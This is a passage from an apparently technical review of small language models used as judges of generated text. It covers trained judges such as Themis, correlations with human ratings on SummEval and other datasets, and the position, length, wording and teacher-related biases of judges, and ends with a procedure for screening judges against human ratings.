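Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models. But they tested no proprietary models, citing cost and reproducibility, so their results can't show how much worse, if at all, small models are.

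### Themis and other trained judges

*Themis* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares trained and proprietary judges directly on SummEval. The paper's own trained judge, also called Themis, is built on Llama 3 8B. It needs no reference answer, accepts any criterion and writes an analysis before its score.

Themis's training data began as 58 existing datasets with human ratings, covering nine tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation, with about half a million samples. GPT-4 evaluated every sample ten times. Hu, Lin and colleagues then favoured samples that passed three checks: GPT-4 gave the same score in most of its ten runs, that score was close to the human one, and its analysis matched both the score and the criterion. About 67,000 examples remained, so Themis learned mainly from GPT-4 evaluations that human ratings supported. The drawback is that the training data contains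 few examples of GPT-4's mistakes.

After imitation training, Themis went through a version of direct preference optimisation that takes the size of a scoring error into account:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))] − α × |score gap|)

The good evaluation has GPT-4's most frequent score, the bad one has a different score, and the score gap is the difference between them. Suppose the model's preference for the good evaluation, the term that starts with β, is 2, and α is 1. If the bad score is 1 point off, the loss is 0.31. If it is 3 points off, the loss is 1.31, so training keeps increasing the model's preference for the good evaluation. Selene Mini's loss does not depend on the score gap.

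Each change to the method improved the results modestly. The average Spearman correlation over six tasks was 0.508 with imitation alone, 0.528 with ordinary preference optimisation and 0.542 with the modified loss. Selecting the data mattered at least as much. Training on 67,000 unselected examples gave 0.476, and training on the whole collection gave 0.493.

The next table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval, Topical-Chat (replies in conversations) and MANS (short stories). Themis was not trained on any of these datasets.

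| Judge | Type | SummEval | Topical-Chat | MANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | Trained | 0.553 | 0.725 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 with G-Eval | Prompted | 0.523 | 0.588 | – |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 0.511 | 0.746 | 0.473 |
| UniEval | Trained | 0.474 | 0.577 | – |
| Auto-J 13B | Trained | 0.198 | 0.425 | 0.380 |
| Prometheus 13B | Trained | 0.163 | 0.434 | 0.007 |

UniEval, a trained metric from 2022, can score separate criteria but writes no critique. On SummEval, it came within 0.05 of GPT-4 with G-Eval. Auto-J and the first Prometheus did far worse, although both are larger than Themis. Auto-J can't score one criterion at a time, so Hu, Lin and colleagues compared its overall score with the human ratings for each criterion. Prometheus does accept a criterion, but its training on answers by GPT-4 may not have prepared it for these summaries.

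Themis agrees with human ratings of summaries and stories better than GPT-4 does, even though it was trained on evaluations GPT-4 generated. This suggests that filtering a large model's labels with human ratings can produce a small judge that agrees with people better than the large model does. But the lead on SummEval is only 0.03 to 0.04, and the GPT-4 results date from 2023 and 2024. Phi-4, which was not trained as a judge, also has an average close to GPT-4's, at 0.520, but with a different prompt.

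The main results for Themis give one average for the four SummEval criteria. The Selene Mini and Prometheus 2 papers also report only combined scores, so the closest result to coherence for Selene Mini is its weak correlation with human judgments of whether a story's events connect.

### Larger models and the effect of the prompt

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the first Prometheus on each SummEval criterion, alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and averaged 20 scores for each summary. The results are Pearson correlations with the experts' scores.

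| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, score only | 0.437 | 0.352 | 0.450 | 0.362 |
| GPT-3.5, analysis first | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.501 | 0.406 |
| GPT-4, analysis first | 0.572 | 0.752 | 0.588 | 0.617 |
| Prometheus 13B, analysis first | 0.352 | 0.343 | 0.376 | 0.298 |

Writing an analysis before scoring raised GPT-3.5's correlation by 0.22 for consistency and 0.14 for coherence, but by only about 0.05 for relevance and fluency. The gain for consistency makes sense because the judge has to compare each statement with the article, whereas it can spot a grammatical error without any comparison.

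GPT-4's correlation with human annotators is clearly highest for consistency, and it is higher for fluency than for coherence. The weakness on fluency is therefore not common to all judges, or at least not under every measure.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared more models on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, has 20 datasets with human ratings and more than 70,000 items. They prompted 11 models, four of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of these four is in the main results, which cover only the six models that gave a valid answer at least 98% of the time.

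| Spearman correlation | SummEval | NewsRoom |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Command R+ | 0.19 | 0.36 |

NewsRoom, another set of rated summaries, has a human ceiling of 0.62. GPT-4o came close to that ceiling but ranked second to last on SummEval, where Mixtral-8x22B ranked first. No model was best on every quality either. The two Mixtral models agreed most with people on coherence and consistency, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 agreed most on verbosity and on whether a sentence or reply was acceptable.

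Phi-4 scored 0.52 in the tests by Laddha and colleagues and GPT-4o scored 0.35 in those by Bavaresco and colleagues, but the prompts differed, so these figures don't show that Phi-4 is the better judge of summaries. Bavaresco and colleagues gave each model the annotators' original instructions and told it not to explain its answer. Laddha and colleagues used a much shorter prompt and allowed long reasoning. In the tests by Hu, Gao and colleagues, changing the prompt and sampling method raised GPT-3.5's average on the same summaries from 0.35 to 0.52, a difference nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x22B. But asking for reasoning did not reliably improve agreement in JUDGE-BENCH, so it is unclear what would have helped GPT-4o.

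Bavaresco and colleagues also found that all 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but call this speculative. The difference may also come partly from the tasks, because the two groups rated largely different datasets. Experts rated the 2023 English-to-German translation set, on which no model in the main results exceeded 0.23. On SummEval, where both groups rated the same summaries, Narayanan found more agreement with experts than with non-experts.

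### Does a narrow range explain low agreement on fluency?

Most SummEval summaries are fluent, and a correlation shrinks when the texts hardly differ. If r is the correlation over a full range of quality, and u is the spread of the scores in a narrower set divided by their spread in the full one, the correlation in the narrower set should be

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.7 to 0.44:

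0.7 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 / 0.795 = 0.44

The judge's errors are the same size as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. The formula assumes a linear relationship and errors of the same size at every level of quality, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations.

It gives a testable prediction for Phi-4. If the model judged every criterion equally well and only the spread of the expert scores differed, consistency scores should vary much more than fluency scores. Phi-4's correlation with the expert scores is 0.619 on coherence, 0.555 on consistency and 0.423 on fluency. To explain these differences, the spread of expert scores would have to be 85% as large for consistency as for coherence, and 59% as large for fluency.

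The averages for the 16 systems don't suggest that scores vary more on fluency or on consistency, because most are close to 5 on both. Scores for single summaries could still vary more on one criterion than on the other. But a narrow range probably explains only part of the low agreement on fluency, since most judges do clearly better on consistency, where the system averages are similarly close together.

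The choice of correlation matters more when most scores are close together. Suppose the experts' average fluency score is 5 for four summaries, 4.67 for another four and 2 for a ninth. A judge gives the ninth a 1, and in each group of four it gives two summaries a 5 and two a 4. The Pearson correlation is 0.91, because the one bad summary has the most influence on the calculation. The Spearman correlation is only 0.36, because most of the ranking depends on the difference between 5 and 4.67, which the judge's scores don't reflect. This may be one reason why fluency looks worse in the Spearman figures from Laddha and colleagues than in the Pearson figures for GPT-4. A developer who only wants to catch badly written summaries may care more about the Pearson correlation.

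Annotator noise is a weaker explanation. If it were responsible, the experts should have agreed less on fluency than on coherence, and they agreed more. Dividing Phi-4's correlations by Narayanan's limits for a perfect judge removes the estimated effect of noise:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4's correlation | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Limit for a perfect judge | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
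| Corrected for noise | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Relevance reaches the same level of agreement as consistency, so noise in the ratings helps explain why agreement on relevance is low. The gap between coherence and fluency grows from 0.20 to 0.25.

### One impression for every criterion

Another possibility is that judges form a general impression of a text and let it affect all four scores. Hu, Gao and colleagues noticed two signs of this in SummEval. GPT-3.5's scores for the different criteria were more alike than the experts' were, and its scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with the experts' scores for another.

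To test this, they took 1,000 good texts and damaged each in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality. GPT-4 made most of the changes, and 40 human annotators checked, on a sample, which criteria each change should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts. The table shows how many points it took off for four of the changes. Faithfulness is close to consistency, and informativeness covers the part of relevance that concerns missing content.

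| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |

These changes resemble the four faulty versions of the bridge summary. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed when sentences were out of order or missing, even on the criteria that these faults should affect. When a text contradicted its source, the fluency score fell by almost 3 points, although every sentence still read well.

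GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended faults but worse at ignoring them when scoring unrelated criteria. The first Prometheus did worst at both. Neither more detailed definitions nor an explicit instruction to consider only the criterion in question made much difference. Hu, Gao and colleagues also had the judge list specific faults before scoring, or check its own evaluation afterward, but neither fixed the problem. GPT-3.5 behaved much the same when the prompt contained no criterion.

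A judge that bases all its scores on one general impression could show both the high agreement on coherence and the low agreement on fluency. The SummEval experts rated the "caught on a manhole cover" summary high for fluency but low for consistency and coherence. A judge that lowered every score because of the factual error would be close to the experts on coherence and far from them on fluency. Coherence scores in SummEval vary widely, so a judge that only separates good summaries from bad ones can still rank them fairly well. The correlation of 0.62 therefore does not prove that Phi-4's coherence scores depend on sentence order. Laddha and colleagues also requested all four scores in one answer, which may make a judge more likely to repeat the same score.

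This explanation fits the evidence better than noise or a narrow range alone, but no one has tested it on the judges in the SLMJury tables. The direct evidence for it comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first Prometheus, and newer models may separate the criteria better.

Training may help judges keep criteria separate. Hu, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test and measured how far scores fell on criteria that the damage should not affect. The average drop was 0.79 points for Themis, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 1.27 for the first Prometheus. Even 0.79 is large, since these scores should barely change. The average also doesn't show whether Themis reacted properly to the intended faults, because a judge that ignored every fault would have the smallest drop.

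In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni used 50 summaries of ten Italian news articles, all written by GPT-4o. Many had a fault in one criterion but were good in the others, so a general impression of a summary was little help in scoring it. For example, GPT-4o shuffled the content of a summary but kept the facts accurate. One expert scored the summaries on the four SummEval criteria and on whether their points followed the article's order.

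Seventeen small prompted judges showed almost no agreement with the expert, with Spearman correlations between −0.18 and 0.22 across all five criteria. Phi-4, the best small judge on SummEval, had a correlation of only 0.01. Seven GPT models did little better; the highest correlation was 0.28, for o4-mini. Most judges scored too high, especially for fluency and coherence, where they often gave a 4 or 5 to summaries that the expert rated lower.

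One would expect this from judges that rely on a general impression, but other causes are possible. The test had only one annotator and was in Italian, while most of the prompt examples came from SummEval, which is in English. The abstract also reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, which are hard to reconcile with overall results this low.

### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

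A language model may contain better information about fluency than its written scores convey. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared prompted scores with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | the task and the earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.25, the perplexity is 4. In the bridge summary with grammatical errors, "find" in "had find rust" is much less probable than "found" would be, so the perplexity rises. The user needs no rubric or parser, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. But the user needs access to the model's probabilities, as with G-Eval's averaging.

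The study used eight datasets and seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Prometheus 2. One prompt mentioned only general quality, a second named the criterion, and a third gave a full rubric. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over models.

| | Perplexity | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
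| SummEval, all criteria | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Topical-Chat, all criteria | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Hanna stories, all criteria | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| TheNextChapter stories, all criteria | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |

Perplexity agreed with the experts on fluency better than any of the prompts. A prompt that never mentioned fluency also did as well as one that defined it and described every score. This is further evidence that prompted judges rate the text as a whole even when asked about one criterion. The perplexity result also suggests that noise and a narrow range in the expert scores don't fully explain the prompts' weaker agreement, because perplexity was compared with the same scores.

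The averages don't cover exactly the same models, because Murugadoss and colleagues include the two GPT models in the prompting figures but report no perplexity for them. GPT-4 Turbo was the best prompted judge overall, so including it should have raised the prompting average.

For Prometheus 2, the only trained judge in the study, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.333 over all the datasets, compared with 0.266 for its written scores with a full rubric. For Llama 3 8B, the full rubric had the higher correlation, at 0.352 compared with 0.288 for perplexity. Perplexity, which is computed from a model's word probabilities, can therefore correlate better with human judgments than a trained judge's written scores do, but this is not true of small models in general.

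Murugadoss and colleagues also report that perplexity beats prompting by 0.51 to 0.44 across criteria about how a text presents its content. Some of the underlying figures are suspicious. For harmlessness, perplexity had a correlation of 1.000 with people, which would be extraordinary on more than a handful of texts. For readability in FLASK, it reached 0.731, but the annotators agreed so little that, by the calculation in an earlier section, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.48. The SummEval fluency result does not have this problem and is better evidence.

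A dull or false sentence can be highly predictable, so low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. The study found almost no relation between perplexity and whether a reply in Topical-Chat used the facts it was given. On that criterion, Llama 3 8B had a correlation of 0.007 using perplexity and 0.226 when the prompt named the criterion. A developer could reasonably use perplexity to help score fluency, but not relevance or consistency.

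### Dialogue, stories and other texts

Results for dialogue vary even more between studies than those for summaries. On Topical-Chat, Hu, Lin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between GPT-4's scores and human ratings. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o reached 0.26, against a human ceiling of 0.56. The two studies used different models, prompts and criteria, so neither figure shows how well large models judge dialogue in general.

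The effect of model size is easier to see within one study. When Murugadoss and colleagues had models judge whether a reply used the given facts, with only the criterion's name in the prompt, the correlation with human ratings was 0.365 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.288 for Llama 3 70B and 0.226 for Llama 3 8B. Larger models seem to have an advantage when the judge has to compare a text with its source. A full rubric raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.07 over the criterion's name alone on both story datasets, but made almost no difference on SummEval or Topical-Chat. Terms like "fluency" are familiar to a model from its training, while the story criteria include less standard ones, such as surprise.

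Hu, Lin and colleagues also tested Themis on rating long answers to questions and rating how well a response follows instructions, two tasks that were not in its training data. These are the Spearman correlations for the criteria closest to the four in SummEval.

| Criterion | Task | Themis 8B | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Auto-J 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Following instructions | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.548 |
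| Clarity | Following instructions | 0.414 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.422 |
| Logical coherence | Long answers | 0.700 | 0.237 | 0.443 | 0.109 |
| Simple language | Long answers | 0.684 | 0.711 | 0.562 | 0.033 |

Themis does well on all four, but the other judges' results vary widely. GPT-4 scores lower than GPT-3.5 on logical coherence and much higher on simple language, which may mean the test sets are small. These results don't suggest that a text's language is always harder to judge than its logic. The low agreement on fluency therefore seems partly specific to SummEval, the judges tested on it and rank correlation.

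There is also evidence that judges confuse criteria on texts other than news summaries. The damaged texts that Hu, Gao and colleagues used also included dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables, and the judges made the same kinds of error on all of them.

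## What shifts a judge's score besides the quality of the text

A judge that confuses fluency with coherence is still scoring the quality of the text. Its score can also depend on the text's length and position in the prompt, how the user phrased the question, and which model wrote the text. Most evidence on these influences comes from prompted judges.

### Position

Position bias is a tendency to choose a text because of its place in the prompt. To test for it, a researcher shows the judge the same two texts twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that responds only to the texts picks the same one both times. If it picks the text in the same position both times, position decided one of the two verdicts.

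A judge that always picks the first text scores 50% if the better text comes first in half of 100 pairs, the same as a judge that guesses. Swapping the order of the texts distinguishes the two, because the first judge changes its choice on all 100 pairs and the guessing judge on only about 50. If the better text comes first in every pair, the first judge scores 100%. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) made this mistake in the first version of *JudgeSense*, a test of how judges respond to rewording. They withdrew it and now show every pair in both orders.

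On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, with each pair shown in both orders. Of their 21 prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, at 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B had the largest, at 0.192, so the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time. Qwen's repeatability was above 0.95, so its bias was consistent across repeated runs. Models smaller than Qwen 3 8B can be more biased. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 prompted judges which of two texts had more of some quality, such as clarity. The two smallest, Qwen models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, picked the second text about 80% of the time.

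A judge that picks the first text about half the time can still have position bias, because it may favour the first place in some pairs and the second in others. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often each judge picked the same place twice. They used summaries of 200 news articles and four prompted judges, all larger or proprietary models. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same place twice on 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

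The direction of a judge's position bias depends on more than the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer in a test of 29 questions. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs on which the order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict, and in 273 of them the model chose whichever text came second.

The evidence that answer order affects trained small judges is indirect. Selene Mini scored 21% on JudgeBench, which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. A judge that guessed, but kept the same choice when the answers were swapped, would score about 50%. The order therefore probably changed many of Selene Mini's verdicts, although the model may also have consistently picked the wrong answer on some pairs.

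A user can run the judge on both orders and keep only the verdicts that are the same in each, which doubles the number of runs. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge call two summaries equal and had it reflect before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. This made the judge more consistent, but did not necessarily make it agree more with people.

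Scoring one text at a time does not completely remove the effect of order, because the rubric has to list the scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced one on several datasets, including SummEval. The top-ranked text changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, though texts with nearly equal scores can change places easily.

### Length

A longer summary often contains more of the important information, so counting how often a judge prefers the longer text can't show whether it rewards length itself. A better test changes length and content separately. If a developer adds a sentence to the bridge summary that only repeats the bus route, and the judge then scores it higher, the judge is rewarding length. If the developer instead replaces a minor detail with an important one of the same length, a higher score reflects the content.

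In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. That share fell to 57% after they limited each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, using a program that counted the words and sent back drafts that missed the target. The limit removed extra words along with any facts in them, so the drop does not show whether the judges had been rewarding length or facts.

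Bellibatlu and colleagues found that human annotators also chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons, so a judge with the same tendency is no more biased than the annotators. For their test, the researchers selected pairs in which the longer answer was better exactly half the time, so choosing by length alone would do no better than chance.

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. The correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and 0.001 for Qwen 3 8B. This is hard to reconcile with the human preference for longer answers on the same benchmark. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time, a judge that agrees with them on 85% of pairs must choose it at least 55% of the time. The correlation could then be near zero only if the judge chose the shorter answer in almost all of its mistakes, which is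 unlikely for so many judges.

Cao and colleagues separate length from content statistically. They asked each judge to compare texts on 87 attributes, including verbosity, detail and completeness, and then fitted a formula that predicts its overall choice:

P(choose A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in text A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer across the two orders. The weight for verbosity estimates the effect of length when the other 86 attributes are equal. On a scale where the average absolute weight is 1, verbosity had a weight of 0.80, so it mattered less than completeness (1.29) and correctness of the final answer (3.94). These are absolute values, so some of the judges may have penalised verbosity.

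A preference for longer answers hurts a judge's accuracy on some texts but not others. The more verbose answer matched the correct label 79% of the time in one dataset that Cao and colleagues used, but only 27% in another. Trained judges also vary in how well they resist bias. Models from 2023 failed on LLMBar's well-written wrong answers, while Selene Mini was right on 86% of EvalBiasBench.

### Wording

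The rebuilt JudgeSense has 880 items across four tasks. In the coherence task, the judge scores SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. In the relevance task, it chooses which of two passages better fits a search query. Each task has five wordings of the same question, and the judge receives each item in two of them. For example, one coherence prompt begins "How coherent is the following text?" and another asks the judge to assign a coherence rating.

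To separate the effect of wording from imperfect repeatability, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each prompt twice and calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts

A negative result means rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. The study tested 25 prompted judges, nearly all at a temperature of 0. The table shows how often six of them gave the same verdict.

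| Judge | Coherence, same wording | Coherence, two wordings | Relevance, same wording | Relevance, two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 56.0% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 70.4% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% |

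Llama 3.1 8B always repeated its coherence score when the prompt was identical, but changed it for a third of the summaries when the prompt was reworded. This was the largest drop in self-agreement of any judge. On average, rewording lowered self-agreement by 18 percentage points for coherence, 6 for judging whether a statement is true, 5 for choosing the better chatbot answer and 3 for relevance. These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on identical prompts.

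Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size does not predict stability within the Qwen3 family, because the agreement lost to rewording does not shrink steadily from 8 to 32 billion parameters. But measuring this loss by subtraction makes an erratic judge look less sensitive to wording, since it has less agreement to lose. A user experiences erratic scoring and sensitivity to wording together, and by that standard the larger Qwen3 models did better, with agreement between two wordings rising at each step in size on all four tasks.

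The five-point scale explains much of the problem with coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 1 to 3 into "low" and scores of 4 and 5 into "high", the average drop shrank from 18 to 7 points. Most of the score changes were by a single point. The coherence prompts also describe only the ends of the scale. A rubric that defines every score might make the judge more consistent, but the study did not test one. A developer can at least keep the prompt wording the same throughout a comparison.

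### Scores and choices that conflict

Asking for a choice instead of a score can also change the outcome. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked prompted judges to score answers from 1 to 5 and also to compare them directly. The researchers counted a conflict when a judge scored answer A above answer B but did not choose A, or gave both the same score but chose one.

A judge's direct choices can also conflict. It may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves no best text. The study also counts cases in which a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. These cases are less clearly mistakes, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

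The table shows the share of pairs in which the score and the choice conflict, and the share of five-answer groups in which the choices contain at least one inconsistency. "After" means after applying the study's proposed remedy.

| Judge | Score against choice, before | After | Choices among five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
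| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

A coarse scale causes many of the conflicts between a judge's scores and its choices in direct comparisons. The two versions of the bridge summary both scored 4 although their averages differed, and a judge could still choose the better one when comparing them directly. The remedy is to use a scale of 1 to 100 and average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as G-Eval does. Most of the improvement comes from the averaging, which alone reduced conflicts for Llama 3.1 8B to 25.3%.

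When a judge chooses between two texts, the usual procedure is to show it the texts in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities the judge gives each verdict across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives text A a probability of 0.80, text B 0.15 and a tie 0.05 in one order, and 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 in the other. The usual procedure records a tie. With TrustJudge, the totals are 1.20 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.10 for a tie, so A wins.

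Most of the inconsistent choices involved ties, so a method that produces fewer ties was bound to reduce inconsistency. The method also raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with human-checked rankings from 75.7% to 81.7%, but that test counted ties as wrong, so part of the gain came from having fewer ties. To remove the effect of position, Zarei and colleagues looked at groups of three summaries for which the judge chose the same winners in both orders. At most 1.7% of these groups were circular, meaning that the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

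### Texts by a judge's relatives

A judge trained on GPT-4's labels may learn GPT-4's preferences and favour texts by GPT-4 or by models trained on its output. The closest evidence comes from large prompted judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

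For each copy, the study compares its win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under the two teachers:

excess = (win rate with own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, averaged over the two copies. If each copy wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, its average is 50%. Since 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%, the leakage score is 20%.

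| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B copies | Qwen2.5 14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have similar preferences, in which case the score can't measure a bias they share.

Leakage also occurred when the link to the judge was indirect. When a copy learned from a model that had learned from the judge, the leakage score was 19% to 22%. It was 9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and 3% when the judge came from another series in the same family. In all of these tests, the judge was a large general model. Li and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which the judge learned from another model, as Prometheus 2 did from GPT-4. A similar bias is plausible there, but its size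 is unknown.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier identified which teacher's student had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry a detectable style. Rewriting them to remove that style reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, changing the prompt did not reduce GPT-4's bias toward its students, but a correction fitted to other labelled examples more than halved it.

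A model may score its own answers higher or lower than other judges do. *UDA* (2025) found differences ranging from 38% lower to 90% higher.

### What judges of many sizes reward

Judges also share preferences that are not biases. Cao and colleagues left out the two smallest models and fitted weights for the other 19, which have between 4 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. All 19 rewarded a correct final answer and a good strategy for the task. On average, they also rewarded following instructions and expressing the right degree of confidence, and penalised harmful content and invented facts.

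Small judges can have much the same priorities as large ones. Qwen3.5-4B's two largest positive weights were for correctness and well-judged confidence. The exceptions were larger models. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had its largest weight on formatting, and Gemma 3 27B had a larger weight on empathy than on correctness.

Fluency and coherence had weights of 0.78 and 0.75, below the average of 1, while relevance had 1.32. An overall verdict is therefore a fairly weak measure of how well a text reads, and a developer who cares about fluency has to ask about it separately.

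Much of the disagreement between judges seems to come from how they weigh attributes that they both detect. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 86% of the time on which text had more of a given attribute, counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the texts was swapped. With a single order, agreement was 70%. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, without any change to the models.

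### One text and two systems

The prompt's wording and the rating scale have their full effect on the score of a single text. If a developer discards summaries that score below 4, rephrasing the prompt can change which ones are kept. A comparison of two systems is less affected by errors that apply equally to both, such as over-generous scoring.

Showing each system first half the time only partly corrects for position bias. Suppose a judge picks the first text regardless of quality in 40% of comparisons, and picks system X in 70% of the rest. If X always comes first, it wins 0.6 × 70% + 40% = 82% of comparisons. If X always comes second, it wins 42% and seems to be the worse system. If X comes first half the time, it wins 62%. The ranking is then correct, but X's lead is smaller than it should be, so the developer needs more texts to detect the difference.

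Length and inheritance are more serious problems in a comparison because they can favour one system on every text. A larger test then only makes a wrong result look more certain. Li and colleagues found a possible example on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking judged by a GPT-4 model. Three Vicuna models, which they count as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than in a ranking by human voters. With only three models, other differences between the rankings could explain the gap. A developer can check for the same problem by repeating the comparison with a judge from an unrelated model family to see whether the winner changes.

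## Checking and correcting a judge with a sample of human ratings

A few hundred human ratings are usually enough to find out what a small judge can be used for, if the developer checks each criterion separately. A judge may rank summaries well for coherence but give every summary too low a score for fluency. It may be too unreliable to filter individual texts but still help to estimate a system's average score.

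### Screening before anyone rates the texts

Human ratings cost money, so it makes sense to discard judges with obvious faults first. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tried out a procedure for this on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two fine-tuned small models wrote feedback on 200 synthetic scenarios, and five judges, three local and two proprietary, scored it on seven measures. The procedure has six stages:

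1. Decide what to measure, and leave checks against known facts to ordinary code.
2. Look for missing scores, scores off the scale and judges that give every text the same score.
3. Compare each local judge with the proprietary judges, using the proprietary judges' agreement with each other as the standard.
4. Test whether any judge favours its own model family or the source of the training data.
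5. Test whether the choice of the better coach depends on the judge or on the treatment of faulty outputs.
6. Have experts grade the feedback without seeing the judges' scores.

The checks found answers that broke off early and a proprietary judge whose warnings of invented content no other judge supported. One coach led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but its lead did not meet the standard for stage 5.

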